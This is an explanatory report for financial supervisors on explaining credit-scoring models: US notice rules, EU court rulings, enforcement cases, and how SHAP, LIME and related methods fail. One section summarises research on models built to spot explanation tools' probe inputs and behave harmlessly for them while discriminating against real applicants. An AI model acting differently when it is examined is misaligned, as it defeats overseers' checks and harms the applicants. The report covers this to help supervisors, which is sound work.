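Some lenders had begun to use models so complex that they could not easily identify the reasons for a refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, addressed this in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a circular to the federal and state bodies that enforce the regulation alongside it. The CFPB took the position that a lender may not use such a model if it cannot then give specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand its own methods is no defence.

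In September 2023 the agency released another circular, later published in the Federal Register (CFPB, 2024), about lenders that tick boxes on a standard form. Regulation B's sample forms list common reasons, but a lender that ticks the closest one does not comply if the real reason is something else. For example, if an algorithm refuses an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be enough, even if the lender believes that the profession predicts income. A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop would probably have to name the type of shop or goods, and could not just cite "purchasing history".

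### Which parts of the US guidance still stand

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 documents the agency withdrew that day, according to the National Consumer Law Center (2025).

The withdrawal did not change lenders' legal obligations. The circulars only told enforcers how the CFPB read the law. The requirement for accurate and specific reasons and the rule against ticking the closest box come from the Act, Regulation B and its official interpretations, which the CFPB did not withdraw. Lenders have lost the agency's clear statement, with examples, of how those rules apply to AI. A lender could now argue in court that complex technology excuses a vague notice, but the rules contain no such exception.

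The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026 in two rules. One narrowed the collection of data on small-business lending (KPMG, 2026). The other, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on 21 July. It covers the discouragement of applicants, special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups, and disparate impact, where a neutral policy produces unequal results for groups the law protects. It does not address adverse action notices, so the duty to give reasons remains in force.

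### How a lender picks the reasons

Lenders usually build their notices from reason codes, standard phrases that each correspond to a model input. On a traditional scorecard, choosing the codes is simple arithmetic. Suppose an applicant needs 90 points out of 150 and scores 75.

| Factor | Points scored | Maximum | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit utilisation (share of available credit in use) | 10 | 50 | 40 |
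| Payment history | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| Length of credit record | 35 | 40 | 5 |

The notice lists utilisation first and payment history next. It would probably leave out the length of the record, on which the applicant lost only 5 points. Ranking the factors this way works because a scorecard adds their points together, so full marks for utilisation would raise the total by 40 points, whatever the applicant scored on everything else.

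Even on a scorecard, the order depends on what the lender compares the applicant with. The official interpretations of Regulation B suggest a comparison with the average scores of either all applicants or those who only just passed, and allow other methods that give similar results. Suppose that people who only just passed averaged 18 points for utilisation, 50 for payment history and 24 for length of record. The applicant is 8 points below them on utilisation but 20 below on payment history, so payment history now comes first. Comparing the applicant with the maximum exaggerates the importance of utilisation in this example because few people score near the maximum for it. A supervisor reviewing notices should therefore ask which comparison the lender uses.

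The method fails when a model's features interact, meaning the effect of one depends on the value of another. Suppose the bank replaces its scorecard with a model built from several hundred decision trees, and the new model estimates the chance of default as follows.

| | Long credit record | Short credit record |
|---|---|---|
| Low utilisation | 3% | 4% |
| High utilisation | 4% | 12% |

A missed payment adds another 2 percentage points in every case. An applicant with high utilisation, a short record and a missed payment gets an estimate of 14%, and the bank refuses anyone above 8%.

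To rank the reasons, an analyst might correct one problem at a time and see how far the estimate falls. Correcting utilisation first lowers it from 14% to 6%, a fall of 8 points. Lengthening the record then removes 1 more point, and correcting the missed payment removes the last 2. But if the analyst starts with the record, lengthening it removes 8 points and correcting utilisation removes only 1. Utilisation therefore ranks first or last among the three reasons, depending on which problem the analyst corrects first.

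Shapley values, a method borrowed from game theory, deal with this by averaging over every possible order. They would give 4.5 points each to utilisation and the short record, and 2 to the missed payment. The convention is reasonable, but it splits up an effect that mostly comes from the two features together. The most accurate reason would be that the applicant had both high balances and a short record, which the bank cannot express with a list of codes for single inputs.

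A footnote in the CFPB's 2022 circular warned that post hoc explanations of this kind only approximate a model, so a lender must be able to check that they are accurate, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. The circular has since been withdrawn, but the problem remains for any lender whose notices have to be accurate.

### What the EU's highest court decided

In the EU, the main source of a right to reasons is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Anyone subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has decided two cases on how these rules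 apply to credit scores.

The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked for the data it held about her, SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad description of its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the lending decisions. The CJEU (2023) nevertheless held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant credit.

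The CJEU was partly concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the lender generally could not, because it lacked the information. The judgment closes this gap by requiring the agency to explain the score. It also means that such scoring is unlawful unless an exception applies. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether German law provided a valid one.

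The case was decided on how lenders behaved. SCHUFA said its clients made the decisions, but the German court found that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. A supervisor could apply similar reasoning to the loan model's borderline applications. If the staff who review them almost never depart from the model's recommendation, the model is in effect making the decisions.

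The second case, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerned a contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer the contract because of an automated credit assessment, and she asked the company that produced the assessment to explain it. According to the judgment, the company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that indicated very good credit. But the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The Viennese court handling her case saw clear signs that the explanation did not match the facts.

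That court appointed an expert, who thought the company should disclose the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert thought the company should also provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

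The CJEU, by contrast, held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The company must explain the process even if it is complex. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation. If the Viennese court confirmed that the reported score differed from the real assessment, the company would also have to explain the difference.

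An explanation of this kind is easier to understand than a formula but harder for the customer to verify. The firm could tell her that it would have accepted her if her income had been higher, and she might have no way to check.

The court's ruling on trade secrets partly makes up for this. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing rights in each case and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access where it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU held that a member state cannot settle the balance in advance. The procedure lets someone independent compare the explanation with the actual method, though only after a dispute has arisen.

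Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives a person the right to ask the deployer of a high-risk system, usually the lender, for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must significantly affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It need not be fully automated, so the right could extend to borderline applicants whom staff turned down. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. Until the Act's postponed duties for credit scoring start, refused applicants will mostly have to rely on the GDPR.

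### Two American investigations

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations about its lending, including its use of AI models (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denied the allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

The settlement, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, describes how the notices allegedly went wrong. When employees declined an application by hand, they picked up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. The models scored applicants partly on educational factors, such as the rank of their school and the type of degree, but some versions of the menu did not list all of these factors. Employees who could not find the real reason chose another one. Earnest also used a model to generate reasons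 automatically. When that model did not produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the application had failed, without any insight into the lending model.

The allegations also covered Earnest's models and its oversight of them. Until September 2017, one model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which was more likely to disadvantage Black and Hispanic applicants than white applicants. Earnest also allegedly never tested its models for disparate impact. Its policy was that its compliance officer should receive written certification that any new lending criterion met its fair lending rules, but the officer never received one.

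Under the settlement, Earnest must have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models for lending decisions and can validate each reason on every notice. This goes further than any of the supervisory texts on model risk, which generally leave the choice of model to the firm.

New York's inquiry into Apple Card had almost the opposite result. Goldman Sachs launched the credit card with Apple in August 2019. That November, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns, and that customer service could not explain why. Others, including a co-founder of Apple, reported similar experiences.

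For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services ran a regression analysis on nearly 400,000 applications from New Yorkers. It found that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and it found no evidence of deliberate discrimination or disparate impact. Many of the couples involved shared their finances but had different credit histories, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage. When the department asked about individual complaints, the bank could identify the factors behind every decision, and the inquiry ended without a fine.

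The department did criticise the bank for poor customer service and a lack of transparency. Goldman could explain its decisions to an official but had not explained them to its customers, and at first it made them wait six months to appeal. The law required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit but not for the amount or price of the credit they offered, so someone with a surprisingly low limit was entitled to less information than someone who had been turned down.

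The finding rests on a comparison of people with equivalent credit histories, so it cannot show whether those histories reflect past discrimination. The department acknowledged that they often do, and that lawful credit scoring can perpetuate inequality.

### When every notice is accurate and the lending is still wrong

Suppose Earnest had added the default rate at an applicant's college to its menu, and its employees had selected it whenever it was a principal reason. The notices would have been accurate, but Black and Hispanic applicants would still have been more likely to lose out, and none of them could have discovered this from a notice about only their own application. If a lender refuses 300 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 150 of 1,000 from another, none of the 450 notices it sends shows the difference. Someone can find it only by counting the applicants and refusals in each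 group.

Whether such a difference is unlawful depends on the reasons for it and, in the United States, increasingly on who is enforcing the law. The CFPB's 2026 rule removed disparate impact from Regulation B. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, this was the first time in nearly 50 years that the agency had read ECOA as not allowing disparate impact claims, and most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed the rule. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* points out that it is unclear whether the courts will agree. Deliberate discrimination remains unlawful, and states can still use their own consumer protection laws, as Massachusetts did. Even a supervisor who can act only on deliberate discrimination has a reason to count refusals by group, because a large unexplained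 gap may be the first sign of it.

Notices are even less useful for judging whether lending is sound. In the earlier example, the bank lost an extra £1.2 million because more of its lending defaulted than the model had predicted. Every refusal notice could have been correct, because the mistake was in the approved loans, for which a bank does not have to give reasons. To find the mistake, a supervisor would need records that link the model's estimate for each borrower to what that borrower later repaid. Massachusetts now requires Earnest to keep such records, including the inputs and prediction for each application, how the lender used the prediction, the price it offered, and whether the borrower fell behind.

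## How do explanation methods work, and when do they mislead?

Lenders whose models are too complex to read use post hoc methods to estimate what drove each result. Those estimates appear in validation reports, customer notices and answers to supervisors, so supervisors need to know how the methods work and how they can go wrong.

### Models that people can read

A decision tree is the easiest kind of model to follow. Suppose a bank's tree first separates applicants who use more than 60% of their available credit from those who use less, then splits the heavy users by whether they missed a payment in the past year. Each branch ends in an estimated chance of default. The path an applicant takes through the tree fully explains their estimate. But a tree small enough to follow often predicts less well than a more complex model.

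A generalised additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. For a chance of default p, the usual form is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Here β₀ is a starting value, each x is an input such as credit utilisation, and each f is the curve for that input. Suppose the starting value is −3.0, which corresponds to a 4.7% chance of default. If an applicant's utilisation adds 0.9 and a missed payment adds 0.6, the total is −1.5, which corresponds to a chance of about 18%. A supervisor can print every curve and look for implausible shapes, such as a stretch where the estimated risk falls as missed payments increase.

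A purely additive model cannot capture interactions. In the earlier example, high utilisation or a short credit record alone raised the estimate from 3% to 4%, but the two together raised it to 12%. An additive model that got the separate effects right would put the combination at about 5%. Developers can add a term for the pair, and a reader can check its values in a small grid. Explainable boosting machines, a popular type of additive model, can include such terms for selected pairs of inputs.

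*Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes one way to build such a model. The developer trains a complex model, uses the explanation method SHAP to rank its inputs, and then trains an explainable boosting machine or a similar model on the highest-ranked ones. A mistake in the ranking might make the final model less accurate but would not make the explanations false, because they come directly from the final model.

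People can miss a model's mistakes even when they can follow how it works. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which supposedly interpretable models made people less able to detect and correct errors.

### Methods for models that nobody can read

Most post hoc methods run the model many times on altered inputs and record how the output changes. They suit models that take a table of inputs, such as income and payment history. Language models, which can produce accounts of their own reasoning, raise different problems.

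SHAP takes the difference between one applicant's estimate and an average estimate, and divides it among the inputs. A supervisor can then see which inputs pushed this estimate up or down. Averaging the size of each input's contribution over thousands of applicants gives a ranking for the whole model. Permutation importance produces a similar ranking by shuffling the values of one input among applicants and measuring how much worse the model's predictions become. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that UK financial firms in 2024 used SHAP and measures of feature importance more than any other explanation method.

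LIME makes many slightly altered copies of one applicant's data, runs the model on them, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The coefficients of that formula are the explanation, and they can depend heavily on how different the copies are. Suppose a model estimates a 5% chance of default for anyone who uses less than half of their available credit and 11% for anyone who uses more, and an applicant uses 44%. If the copies range from 40% to 48%, they all get the same 5% estimate, so credit use appears not to matter. If they range from 20% to 68%, some get 11%, and credit use appears to matter a great deal.

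A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, but there is often more than one answer. For the refused applicant in the earlier example, either lower utilisation or a longer credit record would have brought the estimate below the bank's limit, so the bank could truthfully give either answer. Which change counts as smaller depends on how the bank weighs 30 percentage points of utilisation against, say, five years of credit history. The choice matters to the applicant, who may be able to pay down a balance in months but cannot make a credit record grow faster.

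Feature-effect plots show how the estimate changes as one input varies. The simplest kind, a partial dependence plot, shows the average change across all applicants. In the same example, high utilisation adds 1 percentage point for people with long records and 8 points for people with short ones. If the applicants divide evenly between the two groups, the plot shows an effect of 4.5 points, which is wrong for both groups. Individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots avoid this problem by drawing a separate line for each applicant. Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots add up small changes in the estimate, calculating each one from applicants whose values are close to that point, so they rely less on unlikely combinations of inputs.

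| Method | Question it can help answer | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree or additive model | How does the model treat any applicant? | Whether the model is small enough to follow |
| SHAP | Which inputs moved this estimate away from the average? | The comparison group |
| Permutation importance | Which inputs does the model's accuracy rely on? | How closely the inputs are correlated |
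| LIME | Which inputs matter for people much like this applicant? | How the tool creates and weights the altered copies |
| Counterfactual | What change would have reversed the decision? | How the firm measures the size of a change |
| Feature-effect plot | How does the estimate change as one input rises? | Whether the plot shows an average or individuals |

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that developers, validators and regulators mostly need explanations of the whole model, while customers need explanations of single decisions. A conduct supervisor investigating complaints needs both. None of these methods can show whether the model's estimates of default are right, because that depends on whether borrowers later default.

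### Calculating a Shapley value

SHAP takes its name from Shapley values, the averages over every possible order that came up earlier with reason codes. For an input i, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not include i. There are n inputs, and |S| of them are in S. The term v(S) is the model's average estimate when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the tool fills in the rest from a comparison group. The second bracket is the change in that estimate when input i joins S. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

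Suppose a model has only two inputs, and the applicant has high utilisation and a missed payment. The average estimate for all applicants is 0.10. It rises to 0.22 with only the applicant's utilisation, to 0.16 with only the missed payment, and to 0.34 with both. With two inputs, each order has a weight of one half:

- Utilisation: ½ × (0.22 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.34 − 0.16) = 0.15
- Missed payment: ½ × (0.16 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.34 − 0.22) = 0.09

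The two contributions add up to 0.24, which is the whole difference between this applicant's estimate and the average. Utilisation is the main reason for the high estimate.

Suppose the bank instead fills in the missing values from approved applicants. Their average estimate is only 0.04, and the other values change too.

| Inputs set to the applicant's values | Compared with all applicants | Compared with approved applicants |
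|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Utilisation only | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Missed payment only | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Both | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| **Contribution of utilisation** | **0.15** | **0.13** |
| **Contribution of missed payment** | **0.09** | **0.17** |

The missed payment is now the main reason, although the model, the applicant and the estimate of 0.34 have not changed. In this invented model, a missed payment is a worse sign in someone whose borrowing otherwise looks like an approved applicant's, so it has a larger effect when the applicant is compared with approved applicants.

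Both results are correct. One shows why this applicant looks riskier than applicants in general, and the other shows why they look riskier than the people the bank accepts. A refused applicant probably wants the comparison with accepted applicants, while a validator studying the whole model may prefer the comparison with all applicants. A SHAP result is therefore incomplete unless the comparison group is stated. The choice of comparison also affected the order of the reasons on the simple scorecard described earlier, so the problem is not limited to complex models.

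A model with two inputs needs only four averages, but one with 30 inputs would need more than a billion, so the software has to rely on samples or mathematical shortcuts. Many versions also treat the inputs as independent when they fill in missing values. This can create impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with a 30-year credit record, and the explanation then depends partly on how the model treats them.

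### How often the methods disagree

Data scientists regularly get different reasons for the same result when they use different explanation methods. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies, and 21 said they had often run into some form of disagreement between methods. One described a loan refusal where one method showed that a bankruptcy had counted towards the refusal and another showed that it had counted against it.

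The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on models trained on four datasets. One dataset, German Credit, describes 1,000 loan applicants using 20 inputs, and another, COMPAS, describes 4,937 criminal defendants using seven. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants, so inputs near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit. It was also at least as strong for the neural network as for logistic regression, so the methods seem to agree less on the kind of model where explanations are most needed.

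The methods did better when scored on how many inputs two top-five lists shared. But this is a weak test on COMPAS, because any two lists of five from its seven inputs must share at least three.

Some disagreement is expected because the methods do not all measure the same thing. Four of the six use gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in an input. Two of these mainly measure this sensitivity, while the other two estimate how much the input contributed to the output. The researchers found strong agreement within each pair and strong disagreement between the pairs. An input can have a large effect on the output even if changing it slightly would make no difference, so two conflicting lists may both be accurate. A bank that reports one of them still needs to say what the method measured.

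In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to about 25 people, roughly half from academia and half from industry. In 68% of responses, participants judged that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. In 86% of responses about how they resolve such conflicts, participants described an arbitrary rule, such as relying on a favourite method, or said they had no solution. When explanations disagreed, participants chose the study's version of SHAP two-thirds of the time. The sample is small, and this last result measures SHAP's popularity, not its accuracy. But it suggests that banks may choose a method more from habit than on evidence.

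### Explanations that change when the applicant barely does

Two applicants with almost identical files and almost identical estimates should normally receive similar reasons. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, tested whether explanation methods meet this standard. For each case, they searched nearby inputs for the one that gave the largest value of:

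(size of the change in the explanation) ÷ (size of the change in the input)

A high value means that a tiny difference in the input can produce a very different explanation. In a demonstration with two inputs, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear model, but their explanations of a neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points. Explanations of random forests, which combine many decision trees, also differed considerably between some neighbouring cases in several standard datasets. In a test on photographs, an almost invisible change to a picture of a dog moved the model's confidence only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the map of influential pixels looked very different. Methods that alter the inputs, such as LIME, were generally less stable than those that use gradients.

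These results come from a search for the worst neighbour, so they do not show how much explanations usually vary. Some of the instability may also come from the model itself. A tree-based model can treat applicants on either side of a threshold very differently, and an accurate explanation should then change too. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola conclude that whether explanations should be stable in such cases depends on their purpose. Someone debugging a model may want to see every quirk. For a customer, or for a supervisor trying to understand lending in general, reasons that change with a £10 difference in income are not much use.

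*A Benchmark Study on the Stability of Interpretability in Credit Scoring* (2025) uses artificial and real credit data to measure how much SHAP's rankings change when the data change slightly, both for whole models and for individual applicants. It finds that good predictive performance is not enough to show that a model is reliable. A bank could therefore use the stability of explanations to choose between two equally accurate models.

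### Testing explanations against a known answer

When explanations disagree or are unstable, something may be wrong, but to find out which explanation is right, researchers need data for which they already know the answer. Alonso and Carbó (2022), in *Accuracy of Explanations of Machine Learning Models for Credit Decisions*, created 250 artificial credit datasets. Each had 45 to 100 inputs and about 50,000 to 150,000 applicants, of whom 3% to 7% defaulted. They controlled how closely each input was related to default, so they knew the inputs' true order of importance. A journal version followed in 2025.

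They trained an XGBoost model and a deep neural network on each dataset. They ranked the inputs using SHAP and permutation importance, and scored each ranking from 0 to 1 by how closely it matched the true order. The version of the score below gives the first ten inputs about three-quarters of the weight.

| Model | SHAP: average (lowest to highest) | Permutation importance: average (lowest to highest) |
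|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.663 (0.337 to 0.867) | 0.564 (0.297 to 0.782) |
| Deep neural network | 0.558 (0.322 to 0.727) | 0.555 (0.312 to 0.724) |

A random ordering of 70 inputs would score a little under 0.2, so both methods recovered much of the true ordering. SHAP was clearly better on XGBoost, but the methods did not differ significantly on the neural network. The wide ranges matter more to a supervisor than the averages, because a bank has only one dataset and cannot know whether the method ranks inputs accurately on it. In one example with 76 inputs, SHAP correctly identified the most important input but ranked the second and third most important 10th and 15th, so a validation report that listed only the top five would have omitted both.

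The test was easier than real use because its artificial inputs were almost uncorrelated. Both methods assume independent inputs, but those in real credit files are often closely related. Alonso and Carbó suggest that lenders can reduce the problem by treating a group of correlated inputs as one. The test may also have scored some explanations too low, because it compared them with the true ranking of inputs in the data, not with what the trained models had learned. If the neural network never learned that an input mattered, an explanation that left it out would describe the network accurately but still score lower. This could explain some of the network's lower scores, since the network also predicted default less well than XGBoost.

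### Explanations that are right but do not help

Lenders may want an explanation so that they can fix a problem. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanation tools help lenders make their models fairer. The work was part of a larger study with FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that tests new technology in finance. It covered tools from seven technology companies, along with SHAP, LIME and permutation importance. The researchers supplied a logistic regression and an XGBoost model for lending decisions, and some of the companies contributed their own models.

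The companies first listed the ten inputs that contributed most to differences between groups of applicants. Some then suggested changes to make the models fairer, and the researchers tested these changes on new data, including a set with a different mix of applicants. Two responses recommended dropping the inputs most closely related to the disparities. This did not significantly improve fairness and made the predictions much worse. Automated searches, which compared many possible models or trained a model for both accuracy and fairness, did considerably better and continued to work on the new data.

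A likely reason is that other inputs carry much of the same information. If a lender removes an applicant's postcode, for example, the model may be able to recover most of its effect from property values and shopping habits. So a bank that tells its supervisor it has found and removed the cause of a disparity has not shown that the disparity is gone. The supervisor should ask for the new model's approval rates.

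FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* also used several measures of fairness, and the models ranked differently depending on the measure. It still concludes that the tools are promising and that regulatory guidance could encourage more consistent and responsible use.

### When a firm has a reason to mislead

All of these studies assume that the person running the method wants an accurate answer. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a developer who wants a misleading one can build a model that deceives both tools. The tools test a model on artificial applicants they create, which often look different from real ones. A developer can train the model to distinguish the two, discriminate against real applicants, and base its decisions on something harmless when the applicant looks artificial, so that the explanation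 describes the harmless behaviour.

These studies give no evidence that a bank has done this. It would take deliberate fraud, and probably the cooperation of several people. The more realistic worry is that a firm will use a model that was not designed to deceive but choose a flattering explanation of it.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that this problem has no technical solution. They accept that explanation methods are useful when everyone has the same goal, such as developers looking for a bug. But a bank explaining a refusal has different interests from the applicant, who may challenge it. A complex model's decision rarely has a single correct explanation. The bank can therefore try different methods, settings and comparison groups and give the explanation that suits it best, and an outsider has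 no way to detect this.

In the Shapley example, the bank could easily choose a comparison that hides a problem. Suppose it suspects that its utilisation data are faulty and would prefer applicants not to ask about them. It could compare the applicant with approved applicants and give the missed payment as the main reason. The calculation would be correct, and nobody outside the bank would know that it had tried both comparisons.

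Bordt and colleagues also doubt that testing the explanations would help. An outsider with little access can at most check that an explanation is consistent with the decision. Someone with enough access to check more could test the model's decisions directly, so they would no longer need the explanation. They conclude that where society is unwilling to give firms any discretion, it should forbid black-box models and require interpretable or otherwise constrained ones.

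This argument is strongest for customers, who cannot run the model and see only the decision about them. It is weaker for supervisors, who can demand records, choose the settings themselves and punish a firm that misleads them. Banks and supervisors also both want to avoid unexpected losses. But their interests differ when a model reduces a bank's capital requirement, or when an accurate explanation could lead to a fine. In those cases, a supervisor should give less weight to explanations that the firm chose.

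### What to ask for when a supervisor cannot see everything

A supervisor may have neither the time nor the staff to study a model with hundreds of inputs. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, asked what a regulator in this position should request. In their theory, a lender builds a complex model, and the regulator sees only a simple summary of how its scores relate to a few inputs. The regulator can set rules for that summary, such as how strongly the scores may depend on each of those inputs. Under the theory's assumptions, the lender's best response has two parts:

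lender's model = (part in the summary, set as the regulator wants) + (everything else, set as the lender wants)

The regulator's influence therefore depends on which inputs the summary covers. Most explanation tools are designed to describe a model's average behaviour as fully as possible, so they cover the inputs that account for most of the variation in its scores. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess argue that a regulator should instead ask about the inputs where its interests are most likely to differ from the lender's.

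Suppose payment history and income account for most of the variation in a student lender's scores, and the average default rate at an applicant's college accounts for only 2%. A general summary would leave out the college default rate, even if it caused most of the gap in approvals between racial groups. A regulator concerned about discrimination would do better to ask how the model uses the inputs that differ most between those groups.

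The same reasoning applies to solvency. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess give the example of a borrower with a home-equity line of credit, which lets homeowners borrow against their property. The credit line may be a sign of reliability in good times but of risk in a recession. A lender that wants the best average prediction would balance the two. A prudential regulator cares more about the recession, and should ask how the model treats these borrowers even if the credit line has little effect on most scores.

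A test of the theory used credit bureau data and a model that combined many decision trees, used more than 500 inputs and was trained on data from over 200,000 borrowers. Without constraints, the lender would have been 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. Rules based on a general summary reduced the gap to 0.9 points, and rules based on a targeted summary reduced it to almost zero, while the model still predicted risk well. Requiring a very simple model reduced the gap only to 3.5 points and made the predictions considerably worse.

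These results make a good case for specific questions but a weaker case against interpretable models. The simple model was a linear regression with a few inputs, and a well-built additive model might have performed much better. The theory also favors simple models when the lender's interests differ widely from the regulator's, or when simplifying the model barely reduces its accuracy.

A targeted summary also requires the regulator to know what to worry about. A summary designed to reveal racial disparities could easily fail to show that a model misprices loans to the self-employed. The theory also assumes that the lender wants accurate predictions, and so has no reason to hide anything in the part of the model that the regulator does not see. A lender like the one Slack and colleagues imagined would use that part to get around the rules.

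### How firms can make explanations more reliable

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues recommend using several methods together, because a single method may not be informative enough for a complex model and different audiences need different explanations. If SHAP, LIME and effect plots all point to utilisation, a validator has more reason to trust that result. If they conflict, the validator knows where to investigate. But using several methods also gives a firm more results to choose from, so this safeguard works only if the firm reports them all.

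*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that different explanation methods agree more often, with a setting that controls how much weight agreement gets. It treats explanations as signals to use alongside other checks. This is sensible because methods that share a weakness can agree on the wrong answer.

A bank can also fix its settings before seeing any results. For SHAP, it would record the comparison group, the number of samples, how it handles correlated inputs and which version of the model it is explaining. For LIME, it would record how far the altered copies may differ from the applicant. A supervisor could then rerun the calculation and expect nearly the same answer. This addresses much of the objection from Bordt and colleagues, since the bank could no longer choose a new comparison group for each awkward case. But it could still try several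 settings in private and commit to the most convenient ones. Where a lot depends on the explanation, the supervisor may want to choose the comparison group itself.

The most convincing safeguard is to test the method on models whose behaviour is known, as Alonso and Carbó did with artificial data. The bank could build a test model that deliberately penalises applicants over 60 and check whether its explanation method finds the penalty. It could repeat the test with correlated inputs, with interactions, and with a model designed to produce misleading explanations. If the method misses a large planted flaw, its results should not be the main evidence that the real model has no such flaws.

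There is also a simple check for individual explanations. If a notice gives utilisation as the main reason for a refusal, someone can replace the applicant's utilisation with a value typical of approved applicants and run the model again. If the estimate hardly changes, the bank should have to explain why. It may have a good answer, for instance that the applicant has two serious problems and either alone would keep the estimate high.

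Tests like these are most reliable when the test models resemble the real one. If the bank tests its explanation method on a model with 20 independent inputs and then uses it on a live model with 300 overlapping ones, a good test result is only weak evidence that customers receive correct explanations.

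## Why do models in use depart from their documentation?

An accurate explanation of a model can still give a supervisor the wrong idea of a firm's lending. The firm's documents describe one version of the model and one group of customers at a particular date. After that, the customers change, programmers alter the surrounding software, and staff find new uses for the output. The table lists eight causes of the gap between documented and observed behaviour, and what could reveal each one.

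| Cause | Better documents | An explanation method | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different inputs | Only as a baseline | No | Compare live cases with the development data |
| Same inputs, different outcomes | No | No | Compare estimates with outcomes, once they arrive |
| No outcomes for refused applicants | Can admit the gap, not fill it | No | Lend to a few people the model would refuse |
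| Feedback from the model's own decisions | Can warn of it | No, and may disguise it | Compare with cases the model did not affect |
| Coding and data errors | Rarely | Sometimes, if a result looks odd | Recalculate a sample of live cases |
| Use beyond the approved purpose | Yes, if they record actual use | No | Trace where the output goes |
| Overrides and overlays | Yes, if staff record them | No | Compare final decisions with raw outputs |
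| Undocumented changes | No | Sometimes, if rerun regularly | Compare the live version with the approved one |

### Changes in customers and the economy

The price-comparison site in the earlier example shows how a change in customers can make the loan model wrong. Suppose that, among applicants to whom the model gives a 3% chance of default, those from the bank's own website default at a rate of 2.8% and those from the comparison site at 6%. The comparison-site rate may be higher because other lenders have just turned many of those applicants down, and the model has no input for that. When comparison-site applicants made up 5% of the total, the two groups together defaulted at almost exactly 3%. Now that they make up half, the rate is 4.4%, but the model still estimates 3%.

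The bank may not notice this even if it compares its live data with its development data, because the model's inputs could look much the same as before, so it also has to record where each applicant came from. A change in the inputs can be harmless. For example, if more high earners apply and the model learned correctly how high earners repay, its estimates remain sound.

In other cases the applicants look the same, but the link between their circumstances and default has changed. The 2020 pandemic changed this link for many models at once. UK lenders offered payment holidays, and a borrower who took one generally was not recorded as missing a payment, so a clean recent record became a weaker sign of reliability. A fraud model that treated a sudden run of online purchases as suspicious would also have become less accurate once the shops closed.

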